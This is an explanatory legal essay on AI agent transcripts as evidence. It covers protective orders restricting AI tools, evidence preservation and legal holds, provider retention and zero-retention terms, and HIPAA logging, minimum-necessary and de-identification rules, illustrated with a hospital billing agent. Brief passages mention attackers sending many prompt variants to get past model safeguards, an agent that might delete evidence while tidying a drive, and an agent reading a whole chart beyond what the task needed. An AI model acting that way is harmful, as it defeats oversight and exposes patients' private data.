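De-identification would still protect patients from readers who know less than the insurer, such as outside experts or someone who steals the files. To limit what the insurer learns, the hospital has to hand over less. It could leave out chart pages unrelated to the disputed claims or agree to a small random sample of runs. It could also let the insurer's expert examine transcripts on a hospital computer and take away only the results. If the lawsuit concerns a single patient whom both sides can already name, removing the name achieves almost nothing.

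### Protective orders and the opponent's AI

Once the insurer has the transcripts, it may want its own AI to read them. A court can restrict this in a protective order if a party shows good cause. The *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas include a model order with an optional clause on AI. Under that clause, anyone who submits confidential information to an AI tool must ensure that they can delete the information when the case ends, that no unauthorised person can access it, and that the tool runs in a secure environment.

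The model order also counts extracts and summaries containing confidential information as copies, which the recipient must return or destroy after the case. If the insurer's agent read the hospital's transcripts, its own transcript and memory notes would contain such copies. Lawyers may keep their work product if it doesn't repeat substantial portions of the confidential material word for word, but a raw transcript often would. According to the guidelines, a court cannot order an outsider to obey a protective order, so an AI provider would be bound only by its contract or by an agreement it had signed.

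*Airbnb v. Tillman*, the trademark case about OpenAI's Codex agent, centered on a stricter version of the AI clause, and Robinson traces how the clause changed. The March 2026 order required a party that "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool to first certify each of the three safeguards in writing. Airbnb then gave Alan Tillman files including marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report. In April it reminded him by email of the procedure required before "uploading" them to any AI tool, and he replied that he would comply.

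At his deposition in July, Tillman said that he had used ChatGPT to help draft "pretty much every document" in the case. He maintained that this had not involved uploading, but acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report. In August he explained that a Codex project had permission to open the folder of Airbnb's files whenever it worked on the case. He could confirm that he had later erased the folder and the saved outputs, but not whether copies remained in the provider's backups.

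Magistrate judge Jennifer Wieland told the parties in September that she could not accept Tillman's argument "under any read of the English language". In October the court temporarily barred both sides from giving AI platforms access to each other's confidential material. Tillman proposed new wording that would count an AI program's intentional retrieval or review of a file as submission, even if the file stayed on the user's disk. In her order of 2 December, Wieland called the change unnecessary and noted that Tillman's conduct met the definition he had proposed.

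She permanently barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move that material out of his tools' reach, with deadlines from 9 to 31 December. She also awarded Airbnb its reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings Tillman had prepared with it. Either side can ask the district judge to review the order.

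The result makes technical sense because Codex works on files on the user's computer but normally sends their text to a model on OpenAI's servers. It is still unclear whether giving an agent access to a file breaks such an order if the agent never opens it. Wieland's remark in September referred to access to all the documents, while her reply to Tillman's proposed wording relied on what the program had reviewed. If only review counts, a log of the files opened could limit a party's liability. A lawyer can avoid the question by keeping an opponent's confidential files out of any folder an agent can reach.

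Kirkland & Ellis (2026) report that the court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* amended its protective order in October 2025 to say that confidential documents "shall not be uploaded onto any AI platform". Tillman's defence would have been stronger under that order, because "uploaded" suggests a deliberate transfer more than "submitted" does.

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, decided in the same district in March 2026, the parties disputed which AI tools they could use. People living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City are suing its successive owners over emissions. When handling confidential information, the parties were effectively limited by the original protective order to closed AI tools, which do not learn from what users enter. The owners asked to extend that limit to everything produced in discovery. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum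 and Order*, the residents objected that this would raise their costs and restrict their freedom of speech, and that the owners had offered no expert evidence of the danger.

Magistrate judge Angel Mitchell granted the owners' request. She wrote that the residents had not estimated the extra cost and that both sides could still use closed tools. They also remained free to publish documents that were not confidential. Oddly, the residents may therefore post such a document on a public website but may not paste it into an open chatbot. Mitchell answered that open tools can expose information on a much larger scale and that nobody can effectively retrieve it from them. She also noted that the plant is part of a critical industry and that submitting documents in bulk might breach European privacy law.

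The argument about retrieval is weak for documents that anyone may publish, since nobody can retrieve those from the internet either. Mitchell argues more convincingly that companies will produce fewer files or redact more if they expect the files to end up in a public chatbot. The hospital would have the same incentive with its agent's transcripts.

Tillman said his account was at least at ChatGPT's Business level, which might have qualified as a closed tool under the *Jeffries* order. He still broke the order in his own case because he had certified nothing. The hospital would therefore want a protective order that limits the insurer to closed tools and requires written certification. The order should also define "submit" to include giving an agent access, and require the insurer to delete its agent's transcripts and memory notes along with the files.

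## Deletion, legal holds and services that store nothing

The insurer can obtain only transcripts that still exist. American law has no general rule requiring companies to keep their agents' transcripts, although some industries have record-keeping duties, and most companies delete old data on a schedule. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), a case about the accounting firm that shredded papers on its client Enron, the Supreme Court remarked that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. Managers may ordinarily tell their staff to follow such a policy. Deletion becomes legally risky when a lawsuit or investigation is expected.

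### When the duty to preserve begins

A company must preserve relevant information once it can reasonably foresee litigation. Judges developed this duty case by case. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court may do when a party loses electronic records, but it creates no duty to preserve them, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains. To comply with the duty, a company issues a legal hold, which suspends routine deletion of anything that may matter to the dispute.

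It is often unclear when the duty to preserve records starts. In notes reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, the committee that drafted the rule told courts to consider how much warning the party had of a lawsuit and of which records would matter in it, and warned them against hindsight. A letter in which the insurer's lawyers accuse the hospital of concealment would surely be enough. A routine refusal of one claim probably wouldn't be, since the hospital receives those all the time.

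To protect the lawyers' memo as work product, the hospital must say that it anticipated a lawsuit when the lawyers wrote it. Some federal courts have reasoned that a lawsuit foreseeable enough for work-product protection is also foreseeable enough to trigger the duty to preserve evidence. The insurer could therefore argue that the hospital should have stopped deleting transcripts of its appeals on the date of the memo, before anyone had complained. Lawyers who write such a memo should consider a legal hold at the same time.

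A company may also break a different retention rule, such as an industry regulation or its own policy. The committee said courts may consider this, but that it doesn't prove the company failed to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit.

### What a court can do about a lost log

Rule 37(e) applies if a party should have preserved electronic information for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to protect it, and cannot restore or replace it. The consequences depend on the court's other findings.

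| Finding | What the court may do |
|---|---|
| The loss prejudiced the other side | Take measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice, such as excluding a related piece of evidence or letting both sides tell the jury about the loss |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the information | Presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment by default |

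If the hospital lost the transcript of the billing run, it could rebuild most of it from other systems, but not the agent's written reasoning. It could run the agent again on the same documents, but the new reasoning would only be evidence of what the model might have written the first time.

Reasonable steps to preserve evidence need not be perfect. According to the e-Discovery Team text, a party may choose a cheaper method of preservation if it is substantially as effective as a more expensive one, and courts should expect less of an individual than of an experienced litigant. Routine deletion in good faith counts in a party's favour, though the party may have to interrupt it once a lawsuit is likely. According to the 2006 notes to an earlier version of the rule, a party also may not let an automatic system keep running in order to destroy evidence it has to keep.

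The severe penalties require intent. Before 2015, the Second Circuit allowed judges to tell juries that lost evidence was probably unfavourable to the party that lost it, even if that party had only been negligent. The committee rejected this because a careless party may just as easily lose evidence that would have helped it. But inaction can be evidence of intent. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees chose to save them, and Google still left that choice to employees after app developers and others sued it over its app store. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation, and the jury in Epic Games' case was told it could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google.

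Rule 37(e) covers only civil cases in federal court. A 2002 criminal statute sets a prison term of up to 20 years for anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun.

### Logs that never existed

If the hospital had never saved its agent's transcripts, the wording of Rule 37(e) would favour it. The rule applies to information that a party has "lost", and a record that never existed is hard to describe as lost. Courts also generally hold that the duty to preserve evidence does not include a duty to create it. The point is unsettled, however, because no court appears to have applied the rule to an agent's log that nobody created.

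The insurer's best reply would be that the transcript did exist briefly. The hospital's software had to hold the chart, the memo and the model's reasoning in memory to carry out each step, and then discarded them. *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007) gives this argument some support. In that case, film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site kept no log of its visitors' requests, but the requests passed through its servers' working memory. A federal magistrate judge in California held that this data counted as stored information and ordered the site to start keeping it, with visitors' addresses masked. She declined to penalise the site for discarding earlier data.

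One trial court made that ruling before the current Rule 37(e) took effect, and the case involved small amounts of data. The ruling suggests that a court could order the hospital to log its agent's future runs but would hesitate to punish the hospital for not logging past ones. The foundation is in a weaker position, because its expert's assistant wrote his experimental prompts for a lawsuit already under way and never saved them.

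The answer could depend on when the logging stopped. Soon after the defendants in *FTC v. Noland* (2021) learned that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating them, they moved their conversations to Signal, a messaging app, and set it to delete messages automatically. A court in Arizona drew an adverse inference. A hospital that switched off its agent's logging the day after the insurer complained would risk the same inference, even though it would destroy no existing file.

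### The order to keep deleted chats

The news publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI shows how far a court can override scheduled deletion. The publishers complained in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT's output logs. At a hearing on 22 January, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order the company to keep all the logs. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. OpenAI opposed an order to preserve everything, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

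The publishers tried again, but OpenAI still did not say in its replies whether it would set those chats aside without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, set out the company's position in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, most paid versions, and customers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), as most agents do. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, and it had no effect on API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

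Within days, Wang declined to reconsider. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) reports that she thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. District judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. People delete chats for many other reasons, so a deletion is weak evidence that a particular user infringed copyright. But if people with something to hide delete more, the chats that remain may not be representative.

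The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved their terms on 9 October. Under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI's ongoing duty ended as of 26 September, with these exceptions:

- OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
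- It had to go on preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, many of them news sites, wherever the requests came from.
- Its ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) continued.

In an October update, Lightcap wrote that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data, which dated from April to September 2025.

A provider's promise to delete data therefore lasts only until a court orders otherwise. OpenAI's policies promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them", and probably few customers expected that exception to apply to all of them at once. If the hospital's agent had used OpenAI's API without zero retention that summer, OpenAI would have kept patients' details because of a copyright dispute that involved neither the hospital nor its patients. Even without such an order, a customer can rarely verify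 deletion, as Alan Tillman found when he could not vouch for his provider's backups.

Willison predicted that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not undermine. But any provider that stores data and does business in the United States could face a similar order, so a customer is better protected by a provider that never stores the data. Maatman and colleagues expect more such orders and advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. One dispute over billions of chats is weak evidence of a trend, but their advice is sound because OpenAI seems to have lost the argument by not saying whether it would separate the disputed chats.

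The duty applies equally to companies that use AI. OpenAI, which the New York Times is suing, claims in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the newspaper secretly deleted evidence of its own staff's use of OpenAI's models, and that nobody disputed this in court.

### Zero data retention

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero data retention to approved business customers, but with different exceptions.

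| Exception | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected misuse | Keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for human review | May keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years |
| Particular models | May withdraw zero retention for a model from a specific customer, with written notice | Requires 30 days' storage for its most capable models, unless it authorises otherwise or the customer uses its newer arrangement |
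| Stored files | Keeps them until the customer deletes them or they expire | The same |
| Short-term caches | May hold encrypted data derived from prompts for up to 24 hours | Holds similar data in memory for a limited time |

Anthropic reserves the right to keep data where the law requires it, regardless of the customer's contract. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are automated checks for misuse, so some record of a run may remain even if the text does not.

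During a run, an agent can use features that zero retention does not cover. If it uses Anthropic's code-execution tool, Anthropic may keep the data in that workspace for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns zero-retention customers not to rely on its API to block such features, so the hospital would have to remove them from the agent's list of tools. Deployers should also check their settings for agents that run on employees' own computers. Anthropic's compliance service stores transcripts from those agents for six years by default, although it does not capture zero-retention sessions.

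A company that uses Claude through another firm's cloud may be subject to different terms. When Google manages the Claude models on its cloud, Google is the data processor and its retention terms apply. The 30-day rule for the most capable models still applies, but the retained data stays in Google's environment.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the rule, which took effect on 9 June, helps catch attackers who send hundreds of slightly different prompts in the hope that one will get past a model's safeguards. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. A small group may review it through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each review. Such a log could help the hospital show that few people had seen its lawyers' advice.

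Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that under Anthropic's newer customer-controlled storage system, the customer also holds the encryption keys and receives misuse alerts instead of Anthropic's staff. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, customers can apply their own retention policies to the stored data. These controls benefit privacy, but a hospital that controls the store could have to search it in a lawsuit. An alert about its agent might also put the hospital on notice that a dispute was likely, and so start its duty to preserve evidence.

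A provider's zero-retention policy doesn't affect the copies of logs on the hospital's own servers or at its monitoring vendor. A hospital that tells a court it has no logs because its provider stores nothing could be badly wrong.

### The Justice Department's question

In a memo to federal prosecutors on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, calls AI "Super Intelligence", as an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to do. *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Goudsward, 2026) reported that the department told its employees in October to use the term in most circumstances. The memo defines the term using the broad definition of AI already in federal law, so the term covers a billing agent as well as the most advanced models.

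According to Robinson, prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the system did and of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved. The memo gives zero data retention as an example of a choice they should examine. They should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

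The memo creates no new duties, and Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that it requires no particular record-keeping procedure. A company therefore commits no offence merely by choosing zero retention. But prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges, and a company that cannot explain what its agent did may find it harder to get credit for its programme. The memo allows prosecutors to give credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. They may also find a company's controls deficient without treating that as proof of criminal intent.

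The Department of Justice (2026) presented the guidance as a way to make its assessments predictable, but Robinson notes that it remains to be seen how prosecutors will treat companies that kept few records because of privacy law. The hospital could reasonably argue that zero retention at the provider is a sound choice for patients' charts if its own records show who approved each appeal and what the agent sent. Without records of its own, it would have little evidence to support that argument.

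### Reasons to delete and reasons for suspicion

Short retention limits the damage from a data breach. A thief who stole two years of the billing agent's transcripts would get thousands of charts without breaking into the chart system. With a 30-day limit, the thief would get only the latest month. Patients gain nothing from having a second copy of their records in a billing log. Old transcripts are also cheap to store but can be expensive in a lawsuit, because lawyers may have to search every one for privileged passages before handing it over.

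Companies also delete transcripts because an opponent might use them. After *Arthur Andersen*, that motive does not make an ordinary retention policy improper, provided the company suspends the policy when the duty to preserve arises. But the motive gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that federal agencies which create no records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. The same worry applies to a company whose agent decides whom to pay or refuse. Misconduct may also be discovered months later, as when Anthropic's staff found in August a break-in that had happened in January.

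The reasons for short retention apply much more strongly to content than to bare records of actions. A chart or a legal memo can do great harm if it leaks, but a line recording that a named specialist approved an appeal at 14:32 reveals little. A hospital that deletes both after 30 days can't justify deleting the approval records by pointing to the risk of leaked charts and memos. Its position would be better if it had written down its reasons before any dispute, applied the policy to successful and failed runs alike, and kept the approval records longer.

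Deletion can hurt the company too. If the hospital's agent had a good medical reason to lead with nerve symptoms, the transcript may be the best evidence of it. Without the transcript, the insurer can point to an appeal that left out the gap in physiotherapy and invite the jury to guess why.

### A complaint on day 20

Suppose that the hospital deletes transcripts after 30 days, and that its agent filed the appeal on 1 September 2026.

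| Date | Event | Effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September (day 0) | The agent files the appeal | The hospital saves the transcript and schedules it for deletion on 1 October |
| 21 September (day 20) | The insurer's lawyers accuse the hospital of hiding the gap in physiotherapy and threaten to sue | The duty to preserve applies from this date at the latest; transcripts from before 22 August have already gone |
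| 22 September (day 21) | The hospital's lawyers issue a legal hold | Staff suspend deletion for all appeals to this insurer, copy the agent's memory, and ask the provider and monitoring vendor to keep what they have |
| 1 October (day 30) | The deletion program runs | It deletes old transcripts about other insurers but skips this one |
| 10 December (day 100) | The insurer sues | The hospital still has the transcript and can withhold the privileged passages |

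The hold has to reach the provider quickly, because any abuse-monitoring logs from 1 September may also expire after 30 days. It should also cover the agent, because an agent with permission to tidy the shared drive could delete evidence without anyone telling it to.

The hospital may still face a dispute over the transcripts from before 22 August. If the lawyers wrote their memo on 3 August, the insurer could argue that the hospital should have saved everything on its servers that day, including transcripts of runs from early July. The hospital would answer that the memo concerned the insurer's refusals and that nobody had yet accused the hospital of anything. That answer is weaker than it looks, because the agent's appeals responded to those same refusals.

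Suppose the lawyers wrote the hold on 22 September but nobody told the staff who ran the deletion program, and it erased the transcript on 1 October. A court would probably find that the hospital had failed to take reasonable steps. It could let the insurer tell the jury about the loss, or bar the hospital's testimony about the agent's reasons if the transcript might have contradicted it. It could not tell the jury to assume the transcript was unfavorable to the hospital unless it found that the hospital had intended to deprive the insurer of it. If a manager had instead read the insurer's letter and cut the retention period to seven days, the insurer would have strong evidence of that intent, and the hospital could lose the case by default.

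If the hospital had never stored transcripts, it would have no transcripts from 1 September to lose, and Rule 37(e) would probably not apply. But its agent would still be filing appeals to the same insurer after 21 September, and the hospital would be safer if it began saving transcripts of those appeals before a judge ordered it to.

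## Patient information in agent logs under HIPAA

Once the hospital saves those transcripts, it holds a second copy of every chart its agent opens, and HIPAA applies to the copy as fully as to the original. HIPAA's Security Rule also gives the hospital a reason to keep some kind of log, because it requires organisations to track activity in systems that hold electronic PHI. The Privacy Rule limits how much PHI they may use or share. Both rules apply to "covered entities", which are health insurers, most healthcare providers and the clearing houses that process claims. Many of the same duties apply to business associates, the contractors that handle PHI for a covered entity. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces both rules.

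### What the Security Rule requires of a log

The main logging requirement is section 164.312(b), in *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* on eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation. It requires an organisation to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems that contain or use" electronic PHI. Section 164.308 adds a duty to review records of that activity regularly. The organisation must also give each user a unique name or number and allow access only to authorised "persons or software programs", wording from 2003 that fits an AI agent well.

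HIPAA's text doesn't require a full log of every prompt and response, though companies that sell compliance tools for AI commonly claim it does. A mechanism can record that an agent opened a chart without copying the chart. *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), from HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), explains that the Security Rule does not specify what information a log should collect or how often anyone should review it. Each organisation decides that based on its own risk analysis. OCR also suggests looking for tools that reduce the useless information in audit records.

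The vendors' best support is in the same guidance, which lists "all commands directly initiated by the user" among its examples of what organisations normally record about users. The specialist's order to appeal, in entry 2 of the hospital's transcript, is arguably such a command. But OCR was describing common practice, and the example doesn't cover the chart the agent retrieved, the model's reasoning or the insurer's reply. AWS sells one of these logging designs, and even that one masks PHI before storing the log, which would make no sense if HIPAA required the full text.

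Stanford University's *HIPAA Security* requires only four items in an audit entry: the type of event and its result, the time, the user's ID, and the program or command that started the event. Stanford last updated the policy in 2015, with ordinary software in mind. These items may not explain why an agent opened the wrong chart, so a hospital could reasonably keep full transcripts for a while after introducing a new agent. That would be the hospital's own choice, based on its risk analysis.

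When the user is an agent, its ID alone may not show who requested a record. If the billing agent logs in to the chart system through one shared account, the system's log will show that the agent opened 4,000 charts but not which specialist asked for each one. In AWS's design, each tool verifies the identity of the person behind the request before releasing a record, rather than relying only on the agent's permission. A log built on that design can record both the person and the agent.

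### Do raw logs have to last six years?

Many organisations keep audit logs for six years because section 164.316 of the Security Rule sets that retention period for documentation. This documentation includes written policies and procedures, and a written record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the rule requires an organisation to document. On a broad reading, "activity" could include every line of a log.

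A narrower reading fits the text better. Section 164.312(b) requires organisations to record and examine activity, but it doesn't describe the resulting log as required documentation. On this reading, the hospital must keep its logging policy, its risk analysis and a note of each review for six years, but may delete the raw log sooner. Stanford works this way, keeping log files at least until someone has reviewed them and documented the review, and letting each system's owner decide whether to keep them longer. HHS does not appear to have settled the question, so a cautious hospital might keep its action records for six years and its transcripts for much less.

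Two other provisions support that compromise. OCR can seek penalties for up to six years after a violation. Patients can also ask for an accounting of certain disclosures from the previous six years, with the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and the purpose, all of which fit in an action record. The accounting leaves out permitted disclosures for treatment, payment and healthcare operations, so it would omit a proper appeal to an insurer but include an email that disclosed more than HIPAA allows.

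### How much the agent may read

Section 164.502(b) of the Privacy Rule requires "reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for the purpose. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* lists the exceptions. The limit doesn't apply to disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment or to a provider's requests for that purpose. It also doesn't apply to disclosures to the patient, or to disclosures that the patient has authorised, the law requires or HHS needs for enforcement. An agent collecting records for a surgeon could therefore ask another hospital for the complete chart. The billing agent can't use the treatment exception, because an appeal over an unpaid claim concerns payment.

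Section 164.514(d) requires the hospital to decide which staff need which kinds of information and to set standard limits for routine disclosures. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* adds that someone must review each non-routine disclosure individually. The hospital may not use an entire medical record unless it has "specifically justified" doing so. In Entry 4, the agent read the whole chart to make an argument about back pain and physiotherapy, so there is a problem even before the software logs the entry.

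The best remedy is to change what the tool returns. AWS's redesigned eligibility tool, for example, returns only a member's coverage status and network. If the hospital's chart tool returned only notes on the spine, the depression could not appear in the agent's reasoning, memory or log.

When an insurer asks for particular pages, the Privacy Rule usually lets the hospital treat the request as the minimum necessary if that is reasonable, because the insurer is also a covered entity. This would not cover extra pages that an agent sent unasked.

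The minimum-necessary rule governs uses, disclosures and requests, but limits storage much less. HIPAA defines "use" with words such as sharing, examination and analysis. Keeping an extra copy on the hospital's own server isn't clearly any of those, and HIPAA sets no general deadline for deleting patient information. The rule does limit who can read the copy. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, organisations must make reasonable efforts to restrict access to staff whose roles require it.

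The table shows where PHI goes during the hospital's run and gives a reasonable audit entry for each step. HHS has not published such a list for agents.

| Entries | Patient information in the transcript | What an audit entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions (1) | None | The version in force |
| Request (2) | Record number and the refused claim | Specialist's ID, record number, time |
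| Chart query and result (3, 4) | The whole chart, including depression | IDs of the agent and specialist, record number, sections opened, time, success or failure |
| Retrieved documents (5) | Any patients the memo mentions | File identifiers and time |
| Written reasoning (6) | Symptoms and physiotherapy dates | Nothing |
| Email and reply (7, 8) | Three pages of the chart | Recipient, time, pages sent, purpose |
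| Memory note (9) | None, if the note stays general | The fact that the agent saved a note |
| Approval (10) | The draft appeal | Approver's ID, time, version approved |
| Appeal and confirmation (11, 12) | Member number and diagnosis | Recipient, claim number, time, result |
| Final output (13) | Little or none | Nothing |

Even the right-hand column contains PHI, because a record number beside a refused claim links a patient to a payment for care. The hospital therefore has to protect its action records as well as its transcripts.

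### Duties that come with the log

A log containing electronic PHI falls under the Security Rule like any other system that stores it. The hospital has to include the log in its risk analysis, control access to it, and protect it from improper alteration or destruction. OCR's 2017 guidance also calls for strict limits on who can open audit trails, because an intruder who can edit them can hide the intrusion. Where possible, Stanford assigns different staff to grant access to a system and to administer its logs.

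Each company that stores or processes the log for the hospital needs a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what the company may do with PHI and requires it to report breaches. This includes the model provider and any monitoring vendor that receives transcripts. HHS says a cloud company needs an agreement even if it stores only encrypted data and has no key. A model provider with zero data retention also needs one, because it still receives PHI to process it. If the monitoring vendor stores its data with another company, the vendor must obtain a similar agreement from that company. The insurer doesn't need one to receive the appeal, because it acts on its own behalf and has its own duties under HIPAA.

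An agent may call a dozen outside services, and the hospital can add another in an afternoon, so it needs to check for an agreement before it adds a tool that will receive PHI.

If someone gains improper access to the log, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that anyone compromised the information. The hospital must weigh at least four factors:

- how sensitive the information is, and how easily someone could identify the patients;
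- who received or used it;
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk, for example by obtaining a reliable promise of destruction.

After a breach, the hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify HHS within that period, and it must notify the news media if more than 500 of them live in one state. These duties don't apply if the data was encrypted to HHS's standard and the key was not compromised.

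Transcripts make breach notification harder. A chart system can list the patients whose records an intruder opened, but a transcript may also mention an unrelated patient whose case note turned up in a search. The hospital may have to read the stolen transcripts to find out whom to notify. Without a good record of access, it may have to notify everyone mentioned in the store. If a record shows that the intruder opened only twelve transcripts, the hospital may have to notify only the patients in those twelve.

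A patient may also have a right to see part of the log. HIPAA gives patients access to their "designated record set", which includes a provider's medical and billing records and any other records used to make decisions about them. A transcript kept only for security or debugging would probably fall outside it, but not if staff consult old transcripts to decide how to handle a patient's next claim. An insurer that lets an agent recommend refusals would find it even harder to exclude the agent's reasoning, because that reasoning would be part of how the insurer decided.

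This right doesn't extend to information compiled in reasonable anticipation of a lawsuit, which would include much of the lawyers' memo. If the same information appears in several places, the hospital has to provide it only once, so it could answer most requests from the chart. HIPAA also gives patients no general right to a list of everyone who opened their records. HHS proposed such a right in 2011 but never adopted it.

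### Two ways to de-identify a record

HIPAA no longer restricts health information once the hospital has properly de-identified it. Section 164.514 allows two methods. One, the safe harbour, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, most address details, phone numbers, record and account numbers, internet addresses and full-face photographs. They also include every part except the year of any date that relates directly to the patient, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what is left.

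The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify the patient from the record alone or by combining it with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results.

The insurer wants to know whether the patient completed six weeks of physiotherapy, but the checklist would require the hospital to delete the session dates, which are the evidence. The hospital could replace them with day numbers, such as "day 1" and "day 38", but it would then be handing over an edited transcript.

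Free text is hard to de-identify under either method. In a database, software can delete the column of surnames. But a model's reasoning might include the phrase "the bus driver hurt in the bridge collapse", which contains no name or number but would identify the patient to anyone who had followed the news. HHS applies the same standard to free text as to structured data. Automatic redaction misses some identifiers, and it has to remove them from every copy of a passage in the log.

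Replacing the patient's record number with a code doesn't automatically solve the problem either. HIPAA lets the hospital keep a code for re-identifying patients later, but the hospital may not derive that code from information about the patient, so a hash (a fixed scrambled version of the record number) doesn't qualify. An action record with a hashed patient number and the exact date of an appeal still counts as PHI under the checklist.

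Expert determination suits logs better because the expert considers who will receive them. An expert might approve a cleaned transcript for a software company that holds no other health data, but would struggle to approve the same transcript for the insurer, which could match it to a claim. The conclusion also depends on the kind of data the expert examined. If the hospital gives its agent access to a new system, the logs may start to contain details the expert did not assess.

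HIPAA allows a partly de-identified form of patient information called a limited data set. The hospital removes names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates, and it may share the result for research, public health or healthcare operations under a data use agreement. The information remains PHI, so the hospital must still secure it.

Masking can also conflict with storage that can't be altered. AWS's design periodically scans the stored log for anything the mask missed. If a scan finds a patient's name in the second month, the hospital can restrict access and assess whether a breach occurred, but it can't remove the name because the log is locked for six years. A hospital could avoid this by keeping new entries in ordinary storage until they have been scanned.

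### Patient information in a lawsuit

HIPAA doesn't stop the insurer from obtaining the log. Section 164.512(e) lets the hospital disclose PHI in response to a court order, but only the information the order expressly authorises. If the insurer sends a discovery request without an order, the hospital can disclose PHI after receiving satisfactory assurances that the insurer has made reasonable efforts either to notify the patients or to obtain a qualified protective order. A qualified protective order forbids the parties to use the information outside the lawsuit and requires them to return or destroy it when the lawsuit ends.

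Notifying patients may be practical in a dispute over one MRI, but with two years of transcripts it could mean writing to thousands of people, including some whose names appear only because of a stray search result. The parties would almost certainly choose a protective order instead.

A judge can still refuse an overly intrusive request. In *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004), the federal government subpoenaed the records of 45 abortion patients to help defend a ban on a late-term procedure. The Seventh Circuit held that HIPAA had not created a new privilege for such records in federal cases. But it upheld the order blocking the subpoena, because the records would add little to the government's case and disclosing them would harm patients even with names removed. A hospital could use this reasoning against a demand for agent transcripts unrelated to the disputed claims. The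 same reasoning would help less with the transcript of a disputed appeal, which matters a great deal to the case.

### Therapy notes and addiction records

The entry on depression in the patient's hospital chart is probably ordinary PHI. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) explains that the Privacy Rule generally treats all PHI alike, however sensitive it is. Psychotherapy notes are an exception, and usually can't be disclosed without the patient's written authorisation. HIPAA defines them as a mental health professional's notes on the contents of a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the medical record. The definition excludes diagnoses, prescriptions, session times and treatment plans.

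The hospital should keep psychotherapy notes where a billing agent can't open them. If the agent copied a passage into its transcript, the hospital would have a disclosure problem and perhaps a classification problem too, since the definition of psychotherapy notes requires keeping them separate from the rest of the medical record. A therapist's own notes can qualify for the extra protection, but if software listens to the session, it is unclear whether its word-for-word transcript is a note "recorded" by a professional. A summary that the software puts straight into the general chart does not qualify.

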